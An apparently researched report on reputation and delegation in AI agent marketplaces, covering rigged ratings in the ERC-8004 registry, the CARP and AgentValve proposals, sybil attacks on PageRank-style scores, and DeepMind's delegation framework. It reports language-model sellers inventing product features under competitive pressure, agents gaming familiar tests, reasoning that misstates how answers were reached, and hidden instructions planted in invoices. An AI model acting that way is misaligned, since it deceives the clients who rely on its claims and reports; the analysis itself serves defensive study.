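| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one such rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some of the groups behave in ways that independent clients would not. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents. That is almost three-quarters of all the ratings on BSC, and most of them were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those addresses did nothing afterwards.

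The method can also flag honest reviewers. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay withdrawals from an address that they use for many customers, so two strangers can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded programs as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. ERC-8004's designers want apps to cover their users' rating fees. If an app did so by giving each new user a small starting balance, those users would all look like one person.

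The method can also miss cases, since a cheat could fund each address from a different exchange. The figures in the table probably leave out the 80 addresses on Base, which are among the clearest cases in the study, because those addresses got their money through a program.

The percentages therefore give the share of reviewers with linked funding, which doesn't prove cheating. Some of these reviewers may belong to monitoring services that automatically rate thousands of agents, for example on whether they respond. Such ratings can be honest, but they aren't reports from clients about finished jobs.

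The flagged ratings also affected scores differently from how simple self-promotion would. Among agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones raised scores by a median of 9.1 points on BSC and hardly changed them on Base. On both blockchains, flagged reviewers had rated agents regardless of whether those agents offered a service.

Ethereum is the exception, because removing the flagged ratings there lowered the median score by 11 points. Among the agents that a client could hire, meaning those with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had flagged ratings, and the drop was 15.9 points for those that still had a score. Ethereum therefore provides the best evidence of contractors inflating their own reputations, although it has the smallest share of flagged ratings and the highest fees.

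A separate analysis by OB-David, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, covered Ethereum up to 9 June 2026. It found that about 95% of the agents had never received a rating and that registered agents rarely rated one another. People who replied pointed out that agents may do most of their business without recording it on a blockchain. Clients also don't have to register to leave a rating, so an address that looks like a person's may belong to an agent. The result is therefore better evidence of how little agents use the registry than of how often they hire each other.

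### What the standard promised, and possible repairs

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the proposers of ERC-8004 before publication and revised the paper after receiving a reply. The paper now clarifies that ERC-8004 never presented a raw average as a sign of trustworthiness. The standard's specification warns that fake identities can distort such averages and leaves clients to choose whose reviews to count.

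This is a fair defence of the standard, but it doesn't help a client that has to hire someone today. A client new to the market doesn't know which reviewers are honest or which contractors are good. Xiong and colleagues answer that the services meant to rate the reviewers don't exist yet, and that any scoring service would have to work with the same ratings. Some projects calculate their own scores. Helixa, for instance, ignores the registry's average and scores agents on Base from 0 to 100, but this helps only the clients that use Helixa.

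Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard, including a single test for whether an agent is active, so that directories can hide inactive ones. They also recommend fixing a unit and a range for each tag, and reserving one tag for an overall rating.

Their other proposals would make cheating harder but wouldn't end it. They include replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings, and limiting how much each reviewer counts. A median would protect the agent with 1,552 ratings from a single absurd value. An attacker would need more than 1,552 low ratings to drag its score down, but these would cost only about $4.20 at Base's prices. Two fake ratings are enough to control the median for a contractor with one genuine rating.

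Counting distinct reviewers has a similar weakness. One participant in the *ERC-8004* thread suggested distrusting agents whose ratings come mostly from repeat reviewers and requiring a minimum number of different reviewers. A cheat that uses a new address for each fake rating would pass the first test and could pass the second for a few cents.

Xiong and colleagues also want each rating to point to a real payment or task, or at least want the registry to show how many ratings do. Fake ratings would then cost considerably more. Suppose the escrow's fees come to 10% of each job's budget. If the invoice contractor hires itself for nine jobs at $2 each, it loses $1.80 in fees, about 75 times what nine unbacked ratings cost. But it could earn that back by doing two real jobs with the cheap model, since each would pay $1.80 after fees and cost it only $0.15. The fees would deter it only if clients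 gave little weight to small jobs, so that it had to hire itself for large ones.

Reviewers could also put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating. This would make fake ratings expensive, but it would also discourage honest clients, who gain little from leaving a rating, and it would require a judge for disputes.

The last recommendation is to treat all reviewers with the same funder as one, and to stop owners from rating their agents through addresses they have funded. This would have neutralised the 20 reviewers on BSC. But it would also reduce the influence of honest clients who withdrew their money from the same exchange, and a cheat who knew the rule could evade it by spreading funding across several exchanges.

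### The registry in late 2026

Activity has grown quickly since the study. In the spring, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* reported about 200,000 agents and 194,000 ratings across more than 23 blockchains. By October, ASPERN had counted 941,317 registrations and 735,701 ratings. The standard was still a draft in September, according to Singh, although its identity and reputation registries were running on more than 20 networks.

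The new records don't look much more useful than the old ones. Only 22% of the registrations in ASPERN's count had a readable card. 42% of all ratings came from ten addresses, and about 81% of the 93,000 rated agents had exactly one reviewer.

A client may learn more from ASPERN's payment data than from the ratings. Of the 572,437 addresses that had paid an agent, 59% paid only once, while 2,927 addresses accounted for 78% of all payments. A client could check whether a contractor's customers come back. Repeat business is harder to fake than a rating because each payment costs at least a fee, though some of the most regular payers could still be contractors paying themselves.

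## CARP and AgentValve: two proposals to make reputation harder to game

A client that reads the ERC-8004 registry cannot tell whether a rating is true, or whether ten reviewers are ten different parties. Two research proposals from 2026, neither of which has run in a live market, address these problems separately. CARP, from July, is a rule for lowering a dishonest seller's reputation when the platform receives only complaints and cannot check whether they are true. AgentValve, from October, caps the money that clients can have at risk with one cheat at any moment, however many false identities the cheat creates.

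### Sellers that invent features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 brands. A language model writes product listings on each brand's behalf. It is given true features of the product and rivals' current listings, and it can add claims of its own. Buyers prefer listings with more attractive features, so falsely calling a product waterproof wins sales.

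Under competitive pressure, the agents invented features at a rate of 63% to 80%, even though their instructions were to include a feature only if the product had it. The paper's abstract describes fabrication in a majority of listings, but the paper defines the measure as a share of the claims that agents added. The pressure also came from the instructions. One version told agents that their only objective was to beat competitors, and another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers." Part of the result may therefore reflect how these models handle contradictory instructions.

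Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction. Only a warning that false claims lead to complaints and penalties reduced fabrication much, and only with two of the four models. When agents were told to win at all costs, the warning cut fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left it at 81% for Gemma 3 27B and 72% for Llama 3.3 70B. All four models are at least a year old, and newer ones may fabricate less.

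Contractors face a similar temptation when they write their Agent Cards, because listing an extra skill can win a job. But deleting a false claim is free, while a contractor that has been running a cheap model has to pay for a better one to improve its work.

### A penalty with a threshold

The platform in this market sees only D, the share of a seller's customers who complain. Some misled customers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which affects its sales and changes after every round:

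new reputation = r + ρ(1 − r) − penalty.

Here ρ is the recovery rate, the fraction of the gap to a perfect reputation that a seller regains each round.

The simplest penalty is c × D, where c is a constant that the platform chooses. Suppose that ρ is 0.1, c is 1, and 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. An honest seller then loses 0.05 of reputation every round. Its reputation settles at 0.5, half the maximum, because at that level it also regains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 every round. If the platform doubled c to deter liars more strongly, the honest seller's reputation would fall to zero.

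CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty) uses this formula instead:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The platform ignores complaint rates below a threshold τ. In Yang and colleagues' main setting, τ is about 0.075, which is 1.5 times the rate of mistaken complaints. The honest seller's complaint rate of 0.05 is below the threshold, so the seller receives no penalty and its reputation climbs back towards 1.

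The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a good reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set

λ = (chance that a misled customer of an unknown seller complains / the same chance for a top-rated seller) − 1,

which comes to about 3.6. If 17.5% of customers complain and c is 1, a seller with a reputation of 0 has a penalty of 0.1, and a top-rated seller has one of 0.46.

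The threshold protects honest sellers only if they have enough customers for mistaken complaints to average out. A seller with 20 customers exceeds 7.5% as soon as two of them complain, which happens by mistake in 26% of rounds. A seller with 200 customers exceeds it by mistake in about 4% of rounds.

It also lets trusted sellers mislead some customers without penalty, and λ cannot correct for that. Suppose that 46% of misled customers complain about an unknown seller and 10% about a top-rated one, which gives a λ of 3.6. If the top-rated seller misleads a fifth of its customers and 5% of the others complain anyway, it gets complaints from 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6% of its customers. That is below the threshold, so the penalty is zero, and multiplying it by 4.6 has no effect. With these numbers, the seller could mislead half of its customers without any penalty. Yang and colleagues calculate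 that a perfectly rational liar could mislead only 2.3% of buyers, but their calculation seems to use a single complaint rate for misled customers and leave out the drop in complaints about trusted sellers that λ is meant to offset.

For contractors, the threshold would also have to allow for some failed jobs, because even an honest contractor gets some wrong, whereas an honest seller in the simulation never misleads anyone. If half of dissatisfied clients complain, along with 5% of satisfied ones, a contractor that fails 10% of the time gets complaints on 9.5% of its jobs. CARP would penalise it as a liar, even if its card stated the failure rate correctly.

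### The penalty alone did not stop the lying

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with other rules in markets of 30 sellers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under the Beta score, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 89% under CARP without its threshold. CARP also had the lowest total of misled buyers and sales lost by honest sellers with all four models.

A separate experiment tested whether the penalty makes agents lie less. In two of its four versions, the platform kept every seller's reputation high, so sellers faced no penalty for lying.

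| Penalty | Note added to the agent's instructions | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Agents fabricated freely |
| None | Neutral advice to review their work | Changed by at most 4 percentage points |
| CARP | The same neutral advice | Almost no further change |
| CARP | A warning that reputation and sales had fallen | Fell by 57 and 62 points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini |

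The warning, which Yang and colleagues call SPARC, first appears after a round in which the agent's reputation fell. It says that a change the agent made in its last listing is hurting it, and tells it to reverse that change. In the version used for the table's figures, a reminder then stays in the instructions. Without the reminder, agents started fabricating again once their reputation recovered.

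The agents also lost sales under CARP in the third version, but they kept lying, apparently because they didn't connect the lost sales with their false claims. A platform that adopts CARP therefore can't count on the penalty to change what language-model sellers write. The platform doesn't control the sellers' instructions, so each seller's owner would have to add the warning, and owners who want sales have some reason to do so. Even without the warning, a low reputation would steer buyers away from liars. The comparison of rules doesn't show how well this works alone, because all the sellers in it had the warning.

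Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest. Their experiment doesn't rule out simple obedience, because the warning included an order to undo the agent's last change, and in the four versions above only agents whose reputation had fallen received it. When the warning appeared in every round instead, agents became honest even where lying carried no penalty, which Yang and colleagues themselves call compliance. Another result fits obedience at least as well as self-interest. Fabrication stayed near 50% when the instructions explained in every round that sellers lose reputation and customers by making false claims, but it fell to between 6% and 31% with the direct order to reverse the change.

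CARP did no better than the Beta score against agents told to lie as much as the threshold allowed. These agents misjudged the limit, fabricated 47% to 77% of their added claims, and lost their reputations under both rules. An ordinary program that adjusted its lying based on its complaint rate would probably come closer to the limit.

### What the platform cannot check

To set τ, the platform must know how often satisfied customers complain. Yang and colleagues estimate that rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most sellers lie, the estimate is too high and the liars look normal. The platform can't estimate λ from complaints, because it never learns which customers a seller misled. Yang and colleagues choose a value based on assumptions about how trust affects complaints, and leave measuring it from audits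 to later work.

CARP also needs clients who complain mostly when something is wrong. Diagon's clients underpaid for 14% of adequate work. If clients wrongly complained about the same share of adequate work, the same margin would put the threshold at 21%. A contractor could then ruin one job in ten on purpose without a penalty, even if clients complained about 80% of bad work.

Finally, Yang and colleagues assume that the customers are real. Suppose a seller has 100 customers and 20 of them complain. If the seller also buys from itself under 167 false names that never complain, its complaint rate drops from 20% to just under 7.5%, and its penalty disappears.

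### Trust as a limited flow

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) addresses the problem of false names. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to particular other agents, and the system has no reputation score. A client can pay a contractor only if a chain of these trust links, or several chains together, leads from the client to the contractor with enough unused trust on every link. The money goes directly to the contractor.

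Suppose the bookkeeping agent trusts an honest agent H for up to $50, and H trusts a cheat X for up to $10. X creates 100 false identities and trusts each of them for up to $1,000. Every chain of trust from the bookkeeping agent to a false identity must pass through the link from H to X, so the agent can have at most $10 at risk with X and all its false identities combined at any moment. If a platform instead allowed payments of up to $10 to each well-rated contractor, the false identities could collect $1,000 in total.

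With more honest agents, the limit is the total trust on all links from honest agents into the cheat's group. Links within the group do not affect this limit.

When the bookkeeping agent hires one of the false identities for a $2 job, AgentValve reserves $2 on every link of the chain, so that no other payment can use the same trust. What happens next depends on the client's rating:

- After a good rating, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the client gains a direct link of $2 to the contractor.
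- After a neutral rating, or if the client gives none before a deadline, the trust becomes available again and nothing else changes.
- After a bad rating, the $2 is gone for good on every link. H's link to X drops to $8, and the bookkeeping agent's link to H drops to $48, because H vouched for X.

Five bad ratings on $2 jobs would use up H's link to X, and the bookkeeping agent could no longer pay X or any of its false identities.

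As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the cap limits only what clients have at risk at one moment, so their losses can still add up over time. If the bookkeeping agent doesn't notice wrong figures in its table, the deadline passes, the trust becomes available again, and X can sell it another bad table. A cheat can also do honest work for a while to earn more links and then exploit them all. Like CARP, AgentValve depends on clients recognising bad work.

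A malicious client could try to damage honest contractors with unfair bad ratings. It first has to pay honest agents and rate them well, which creates links from its identities to them. Each bad rating also uses up some of those links. If chains can have at most six links, a malicious client that has paid honest agents $10 can destroy at most $50 of the trust between them. It can tie up trust more cheaply by withholding its rating until the deadline and then starting again. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

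### How AgentValve performed

Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They marked five groups of agents as cheats and added up to 10,000 false identities to each group. The amount at risk never rose above the cap. This mainly confirms that the program works as designed, since a mathematical proof already guarantees the cap. The two scoring rules used for comparison let the amount at risk grow in proportion to the number of identities, because Zhang and colleagues defined them that way.

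The more informative result is that many honest payments failed. Zhang and colleagues requested 100 payments between agents, each of about $12 or less. Only 41% went through when each payment could use up to four chains of up to six links. Raising the limits to eight chains of up to ten links increased this to 50%. For 44% of the payments, no routing would have worked because the network didn't have enough trust. A client would often be unable to hire its chosen contractor, even though nobody had cheated.

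In a larger artificial network, where each of 8,192 agents trusted six others, 85% of payments went through under the tighter limits and all of them under the looser ones. Zhang and colleagues expect real markets to become denser as they grow. But they chose the artificial network's links at random, and a new market may stay sparse for a long time if agents can hardly pay anyone they don't already know.

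Processing a payment over a direct link costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, or 2% to 10% of the price of a $2 job. A payment over eight separate chains of eight links each would cost $0.67 to $3.36, which could be more than the job itself. Most payments would probably use direct links, because 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between pairs that had done business before.

### Scores based on network position

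EigenTrust, an older approach, also uses links between agents, but turns them into a score for each agent. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks in 2003. It works much like PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in that an agent scores highly if agents with high scores trust it.

The company Fetch.ai uses a similar score to rank search results in its agent directory, as it explains in *Introducing AgentRank* (2025). An agent's score rises when high-scoring agents send it messages. Fetch.ai counts only the last 30 days and ignores messages between agents with the same owner, to stop owners from raising scores by having their agents message each other. But a cheat can get around this by opening several user accounts, and Fetch.ai notes that it doesn't know who owns agents that aren't registered with it. The score also doesn't measure whether the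 work was any good. *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, proposes a PageRank-style score based on delegated tasks instead of messages, which would at least measure the right activity.

A cheat can inflate any of these scores simply by exchanging links with a false identity. An agent's PageRank score is the share of time a walker spends at that agent while following links between agents and occasionally restarting somewhere else. If the cheat and the false identity link only to each other, the walker bounces between them until it restarts. With a 15% chance of a restart at each step, it visits the cheat about 3.6 times per arrival instead of once, so a single false identity can more than triple the cheat's score.

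In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that PageRank shares this flaw with every score that gives each agent one public number and depends only on the pattern of links, unless the score gives every agent the same number. Tang (2008) summarises the proof in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*. A cheat can use false identities to build a copy of the entire network, joined to the original at the cheat's own position. The copy of the top-ranked agent, which the cheat controls, has the same position as the original, so it must have the same score.

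One solution, used by EigenTrust, is to start from a few agents that everyone agrees to trust. Copies of those agents aren't trusted automatically, which stops the copying attack, although the walker can still get stuck going back and forth between two identities. The other solution is to replace the single public score with scores that each client calculates for itself, starting from the agents it trusts. Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind can resist false identities.

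One such score is the maximum amount of trust that can flow from the client to the contractor. In the example above, the bookkeeping agent would give X a score of $10, and none of X's false identities could score higher. But as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, this limits each identity's score but not their total. A hundred identities with a score of $10 each could still take $1,000. AgentValve prevents this by reserving the trust, an idea from Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces.

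Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that no useful score, even a personal one, can fully resist false identities. Suppose X has worked for the bookkeeping agent, and an honest newcomer then works for X. A useful score should give the newcomer some credit for that work. But X can create a false identity that claims to have done the same work, and a score that depends only on the pattern of links has to give it the same credit. According to Stannat and colleagues, Seuken and Parkes overlooked that X had to do real work first to be trusted. Once that work is counted as part of what the attack requires, the impossibility result no longer holds, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. The practical question is then how much a cheat gains for each dollar of honest work.

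Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be generalizable, work without trusted parties and resist false identities all at once. AgentValve is consistent with this conjecture because it needs trusted parties. Its first links come from "TrustRoots", a set of agents that someone has to choose and that Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest.

### What newcomers pay

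A new contractor has no links, so no client can pay it. In AgentValve, it can buy a link from a TrustRoot for a fee equal to the trust the link provides. To be eligible for a $2 job, the invoice contractor pays a nonrefundable $2 fee. It earns $0.50 a job, so it needs four jobs to make up for the fee. To take on five such jobs at once, it would have to pay $10.

The fee deters contractors from cheating when clients check their work. A contractor that pays $2, does its first job with the $0.15 model and gets a bad rating loses $0.15. If the client doesn't notice, the trust becomes available again, and a second job puts the contractor $1.70 ahead. A deposit like the one described for COALESCE would cost honest newcomers less, because they would get it back if their work succeeded.

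Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that some burden of this kind is unavoidable where new names are easy to get. If clients treated newcomers as well as contractors with good records, a cheat would lose nothing by whitewashing. Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a record. They model a large population in which players meet at random, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes, and prove that no stable arrangement in it produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay their dues.

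The dues have to be at least as much as a contractor can gain by cheating before clients notice. The invoice contractor saves $1.35 on every job it gives to the cheap model. If clients need 20 jobs to notice, it gains $27, so starting again has to cost at least $27 to deter it. An honest newcomer pays the same amount and needs 54 jobs to earn it back. Better checking helps honest newcomers as well as clients, because it lowers the dues needed. If clients noticed after two jobs, $2.70 would be enough.

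Newcomers' dues can be lower prices, smaller jobs or an entry fee. Entry fees let clients trust newcomers from the start, but keep out those who expect to earn little. Under COALESCE's random trials, clients pay for a newcomer's first job instead of the newcomer paying dues. Friedman and Resnick also discuss giving each person a single free identity per market, which they can't replace. For AI agents, the identity would have to belong to the owner, because an owner can create any number of agents.

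### Skill at one task is not skill at another

Even a record with no false ratings can mislead a client if it comes from a different kind of work than the client needs. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives an example from software. Agent α has done 500 debugging jobs and succeeded in 92% of them, according to automated tests. Agent β has done 50 debugging jobs with 88% success, and 30 security audits with 85% success, according to expert reviewers. A client needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million.

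With a single score for everything, α wins, because β's combined success rate is about 87% and its record is much shorter. Chishti and colleagues would give each agent a separate "reputation card" for every kind of task, so the client would look only at security audits. AI-Work and the ART champion IAM also kept separate records by type of task, but grading each result by how well someone checked it is new. A client would give little weight to even ten security audits on α's card if only an automated scanner had approved them.

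A client could still hire α for the audit if α put up a larger deposit, or could start α on less important audits under expert review. If an agent cheats, it loses its deposit, the bad result goes on its card, and its next jobs get stricter checks.

Chishti and colleagues haven't tested any of this. They rank the checks from automated scans at the bottom, through automated tests, to expert review at the top, but say nobody yet knows how to measure the difference. A client therefore can't tell whether 30 expert reviews should outweigh 300 automated tests. Contractors could also learn to pass familiar tests without being able to do the work, or bribe the reviewers. To make this harder, Chishti and colleagues suggest generating new tests and assigning reviewers at random.

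Separate cards also make the newcomer problem worse. The invoice contractor needs five good results in a row to pass the bookkeeping agent's threshold. If printed invoices, handwritten invoices, receipts and bank statements each have their own card, it needs five on each, or twenty in total. That is wasteful if success with one kind of document predicts success with the others, as it may for a contractor that runs on a strong general model. A client could let results on one card raise or lower the starting score on related cards, but it would need data on how closely the skills are related.

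The best evidence is also the most expensive. An expert's review makes sense for an audit that protects $10 million, but it would cost far more than a $2 batch of invoices is worth. A contractor that does only small jobs may therefore never build a record that a client with a large job would accept.

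## Intelligent AI Delegation: work passed down a chain of agents

A contractor's record covers the jobs it delivered, but it may have paid other agents to do them. The invoice contractor could send the handwritten pages to a specialist, and the specialist could send the hardest ones to another agent. The client then depends on agents it never chose and may not know about. Smith's Contract Net already allowed subcontracting, but one team designed that whole network. "Intelligent AI Delegation", by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (February 2026), proposes a framework for how subcontracting could work among agents with different owners. It reports no experiments.

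"Intelligent AI Delegation" defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task, which also transfer authority and responsibility, set roles and limits, make the intent clear, and establish trust. A client that sends its invoices to a contractor must therefore settle the price and also decide which files the contractor may open, whether the contractor may hire others, and who pays if the figures are wrong.

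The intent behind a request is easily lost as it passes down the chain. Suppose the company asks for "this year's invoices" and means its financial year, which starts in April. Its agent passes the phrase on, and the contractor uses the calendar year. Every figure in the table is correct, so checking the figures doesn't reveal the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any request that isn't plainly forbidden, and that such misunderstandings can spread down a chain. They want agents to question ambiguous requests.

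### Splitting a task until someone can check it

Tomašev and colleagues describe "contract-first decomposition", in which a client hands over a task only if someone can verify the result. If nobody can, the client splits the task further until each part can be verified with an available check.

Suppose the company wants its accounts put in order. No simple test can confirm the whole job, but the company's agent can split off parts that are easier to check. One is turning invoices into a table, where the items on each invoice must add up to the printed total. Another is matching invoices to bank payments, where the amounts must agree. Deciding whether a trip counts as training or travel still takes judgement, and the framework lets the client assign such parts to a person.

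Before choosing a plan, the client would draw up several ways to split the task and collect estimates of price, time and success for each. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest adding a field to A2A tasks that lists the evidence the client will require, such as a signed test log. A contractor that can't supply the evidence would have to decline the job at the start.

Checking every part doesn't guarantee that the parts fit together. Two correct tables are hard to combine if they number the invoices differently. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that a client can split an illegal project into harmless-looking pieces, so that no contractor sees their purpose.

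### Choosing and replacing contractors

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries of agents will scale, and prefer markets where clients post tasks and agents bid. In their sample bid, an agent offers to do a job in 300 seconds for $5, with a 50-cent bond. The contract would also protect the contractor, for instance by compensating it if the client cancels.

On a long job, the client keeps monitoring the contractor and can replace it partway through, for example if it is too slow, exceeds its budget, fails an intermediate check or stops answering. The client's response should depend on whether it can undo the damage. If a contractor drafts a table badly, the client can automatically reassign the work, but if something goes wrong while an agent is sending payments, the client should stop the job or call in a person.

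A contractor that drops out might have to pay the extra amount its replacement charges. If the invoice contractor abandons a $2 job and its replacement charges $2.60, the original contractor owes 60 cents. Sandholm and Lesser's contracts fixed the withdrawal penalty in advance, while this penalty depends on the replacement's price. It doesn't compensate the client for the delay. If the unfinished work were saved regularly, the replacement could continue from the last saved copy, but it would also inherit any mistakes in it.

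Clients can also replace contractors too readily, so that a task passes between agents that can barely do it. Tomašev and colleagues propose waiting periods and rising fees for tasks that are repeatedly reassigned.

### A good score from easy jobs

To choose among bidders, a client could use three kinds of reputation record:

- a tamper-proof ledger of past jobs, with their results, costs and delivery times;
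- signed credentials, in which other agents vouch for a particular skill, such as translating legal documents;
- behavioural scores, which rate how clearly an agent explains its work and whether it follows safety rules.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a contractor can fill its work history with easy jobs. A ledger doesn't prevent this, though it does stop the contractor from changing past entries.

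Suppose, with invented figures, that contractor P processes 40 batches of printed invoices and gets them all right. Its Beta score is 41/42, or 0.98, although it would succeed with only 60% of handwritten batches. Contractor Q processes 20 batches of each kind and correctly completes all the printed ones and 18 of the handwritten ones. Its score is 39/42, or 0.93. If a client with handwritten invoices chooses by score, it hires P, at an expected cost of $6.50 including checking and failures. Hiring Q would have cost $3.50, and doing the job itself would have cost $4.

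Credentials for particular skills would show the difference, much like Chishti and colleagues' separate reputation cards. But a credential is only as reliable as whoever signed it, and in the ERC-8004 registry one party could cheaply sign hundreds of ratings. Behavioural scores have a different weakness, because the contractor writes the explanations itself. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so a contractor could do bad work and still score well by explaining it clearly.

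Under "graduated authority", another part of the framework, agents that clients don't yet trust work with spending limits and compulsory oversight, while those with a high reputation work almost unsupervised. This reduces checking, but it makes easy jobs more valuable to a cheat, because the reputation earned on them also brings less oversight. P would get the least supervision on the jobs it does worst. A client could avoid this by raising a contractor's authority separately for each kind of task and still checking a few jobs from contractors with excellent records.

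### Permissions that narrow at each step

The bookkeeping agent may have access to all the company's files and permission to make payments. The invoice contractor needs to read only one folder, and the handwriting specialist needs only the eleven handwritten pages. Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule of "privilege attenuation", each agent passes on only the access that the next one needs. If someone breaks into the specialist's system, they get only those eleven pages.

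To put this into practice, the client would issue a digital token with conditions attached, such as "only this folder" and "read only". Each contractor could add conditions before passing the token on, but couldn't remove any. The idea builds on existing access tokens called macaroons and biscuits. By contrast, the widely used Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, gives a caller either full use of a tool or none, according to Tomašev and colleagues.

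Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can do by deceiving an honest agent. For example, an invoice might contain hidden instructions to transfer money, but a specialist with read-only access couldn't make the transfer even if it tried.

The framework also restricts which agents may pass on permissions. An agent that reads invoices well may be a poor judge of other agents, so it might have to get an outside verifier's approval before it subcontracts. In fields such as healthcare, access would last only as long as the task and might need a person's consent. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, the system would cancel its tokens along the whole chain.

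None of this stops the specialist from copying the eleven pages it is allowed to read. For sensitive work, Tomašev and colleagues would add attested hardware, which the client checks before it sends any data.

### What a chain does to reliability and pay

If a job comes out right only when every link in the chain works, and each link works with probability r, then a chain of n links succeeds with probability

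rⁿ.

Three links at 95% give 0.95³, or 86%. Ten links give 60%.

Checking at each link helps a great deal. If each hirer catches a share c of its contractor's failures and has them put right, the chain succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − r)(1 − c))ⁿ.

If c is 80%, 1% of the work at each link is still wrong after the check. A chain of three links then succeeds 97% of the time, and a chain of ten succeeds 90% of the time.

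These figures assume that failures are independent and that every hirer checks equally well. Agents running on the same model may overlook each other's mistakes, and Tomašev and colleagues list dependence on a few models among the risks to the whole market. If the hirers catch only 40% of failures, the three-link chain succeeds 91% of the time.

Pay shrinks along the chain too. If a client pays $10 and three intermediaries each keep 20% of what they receive, they take $2.00, $1.60 and $1.28, leaving $5.12 for the agent that does the work.

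A proper attempt at the $2 invoice job costs $1.50. If one intermediary takes a 20% cut, $1.60 is left, and an honest contractor still makes 10 cents. If a second intermediary takes 20% of that, only $1.28 is left, so the contractor needs a cheaper model to avoid a loss. The client still pays $2 and may not know how many agents took a share. An intermediary can earn its cut by finding a better contractor or checking the work, but one that only forwards the job makes the result worse for the same price.

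### Measurements of accumulated error

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up when language models edit documents. It tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit was paired with another that exactly reversed it, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. For example, a model split a non-profit's ledger into one file per type of expense, then merged the files back into one ledger in date order. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model saw only the documents and the instruction, much as a subcontractor would.

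The team compared the document with the original after every pair of edits, using a scoring program written for each field. The last column below shows what the score would have been if every later pair of edits had lowered it by the same proportion as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at the initial rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
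| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. The damage kept growing, but more slowly than the formula for a chain predicts. Perhaps the most fragile parts of a document break early, leaving less for later edits to damage. Most documents also had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some edits were repeated.

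GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty, so a client that tested both on a short job could not have predicted the difference. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models returned essentially undamaged. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of six points.

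Laban and colleagues tried replacing their specialised scoring programs with general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4's judgement, but these accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. A hirer that asks a language model whether a document is still intact may therefore catch far fewer than 80% of the failures. Newer models may do less damage to documents and detect more of it.

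*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measures how splitting a job among several agents affects performance. It compares single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent (0.631 against 0.349). On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a team whose agents worked without communicating scored 70.0% lower than a single agent (0.170 against 0.568). Across all the tasks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%.

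The difference came largely from whether the parts depended on each other. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither step needed its own agent. A client that follows contract-first decomposition should therefore ask whether the parts can proceed separately, as well as whether they are easy to check.

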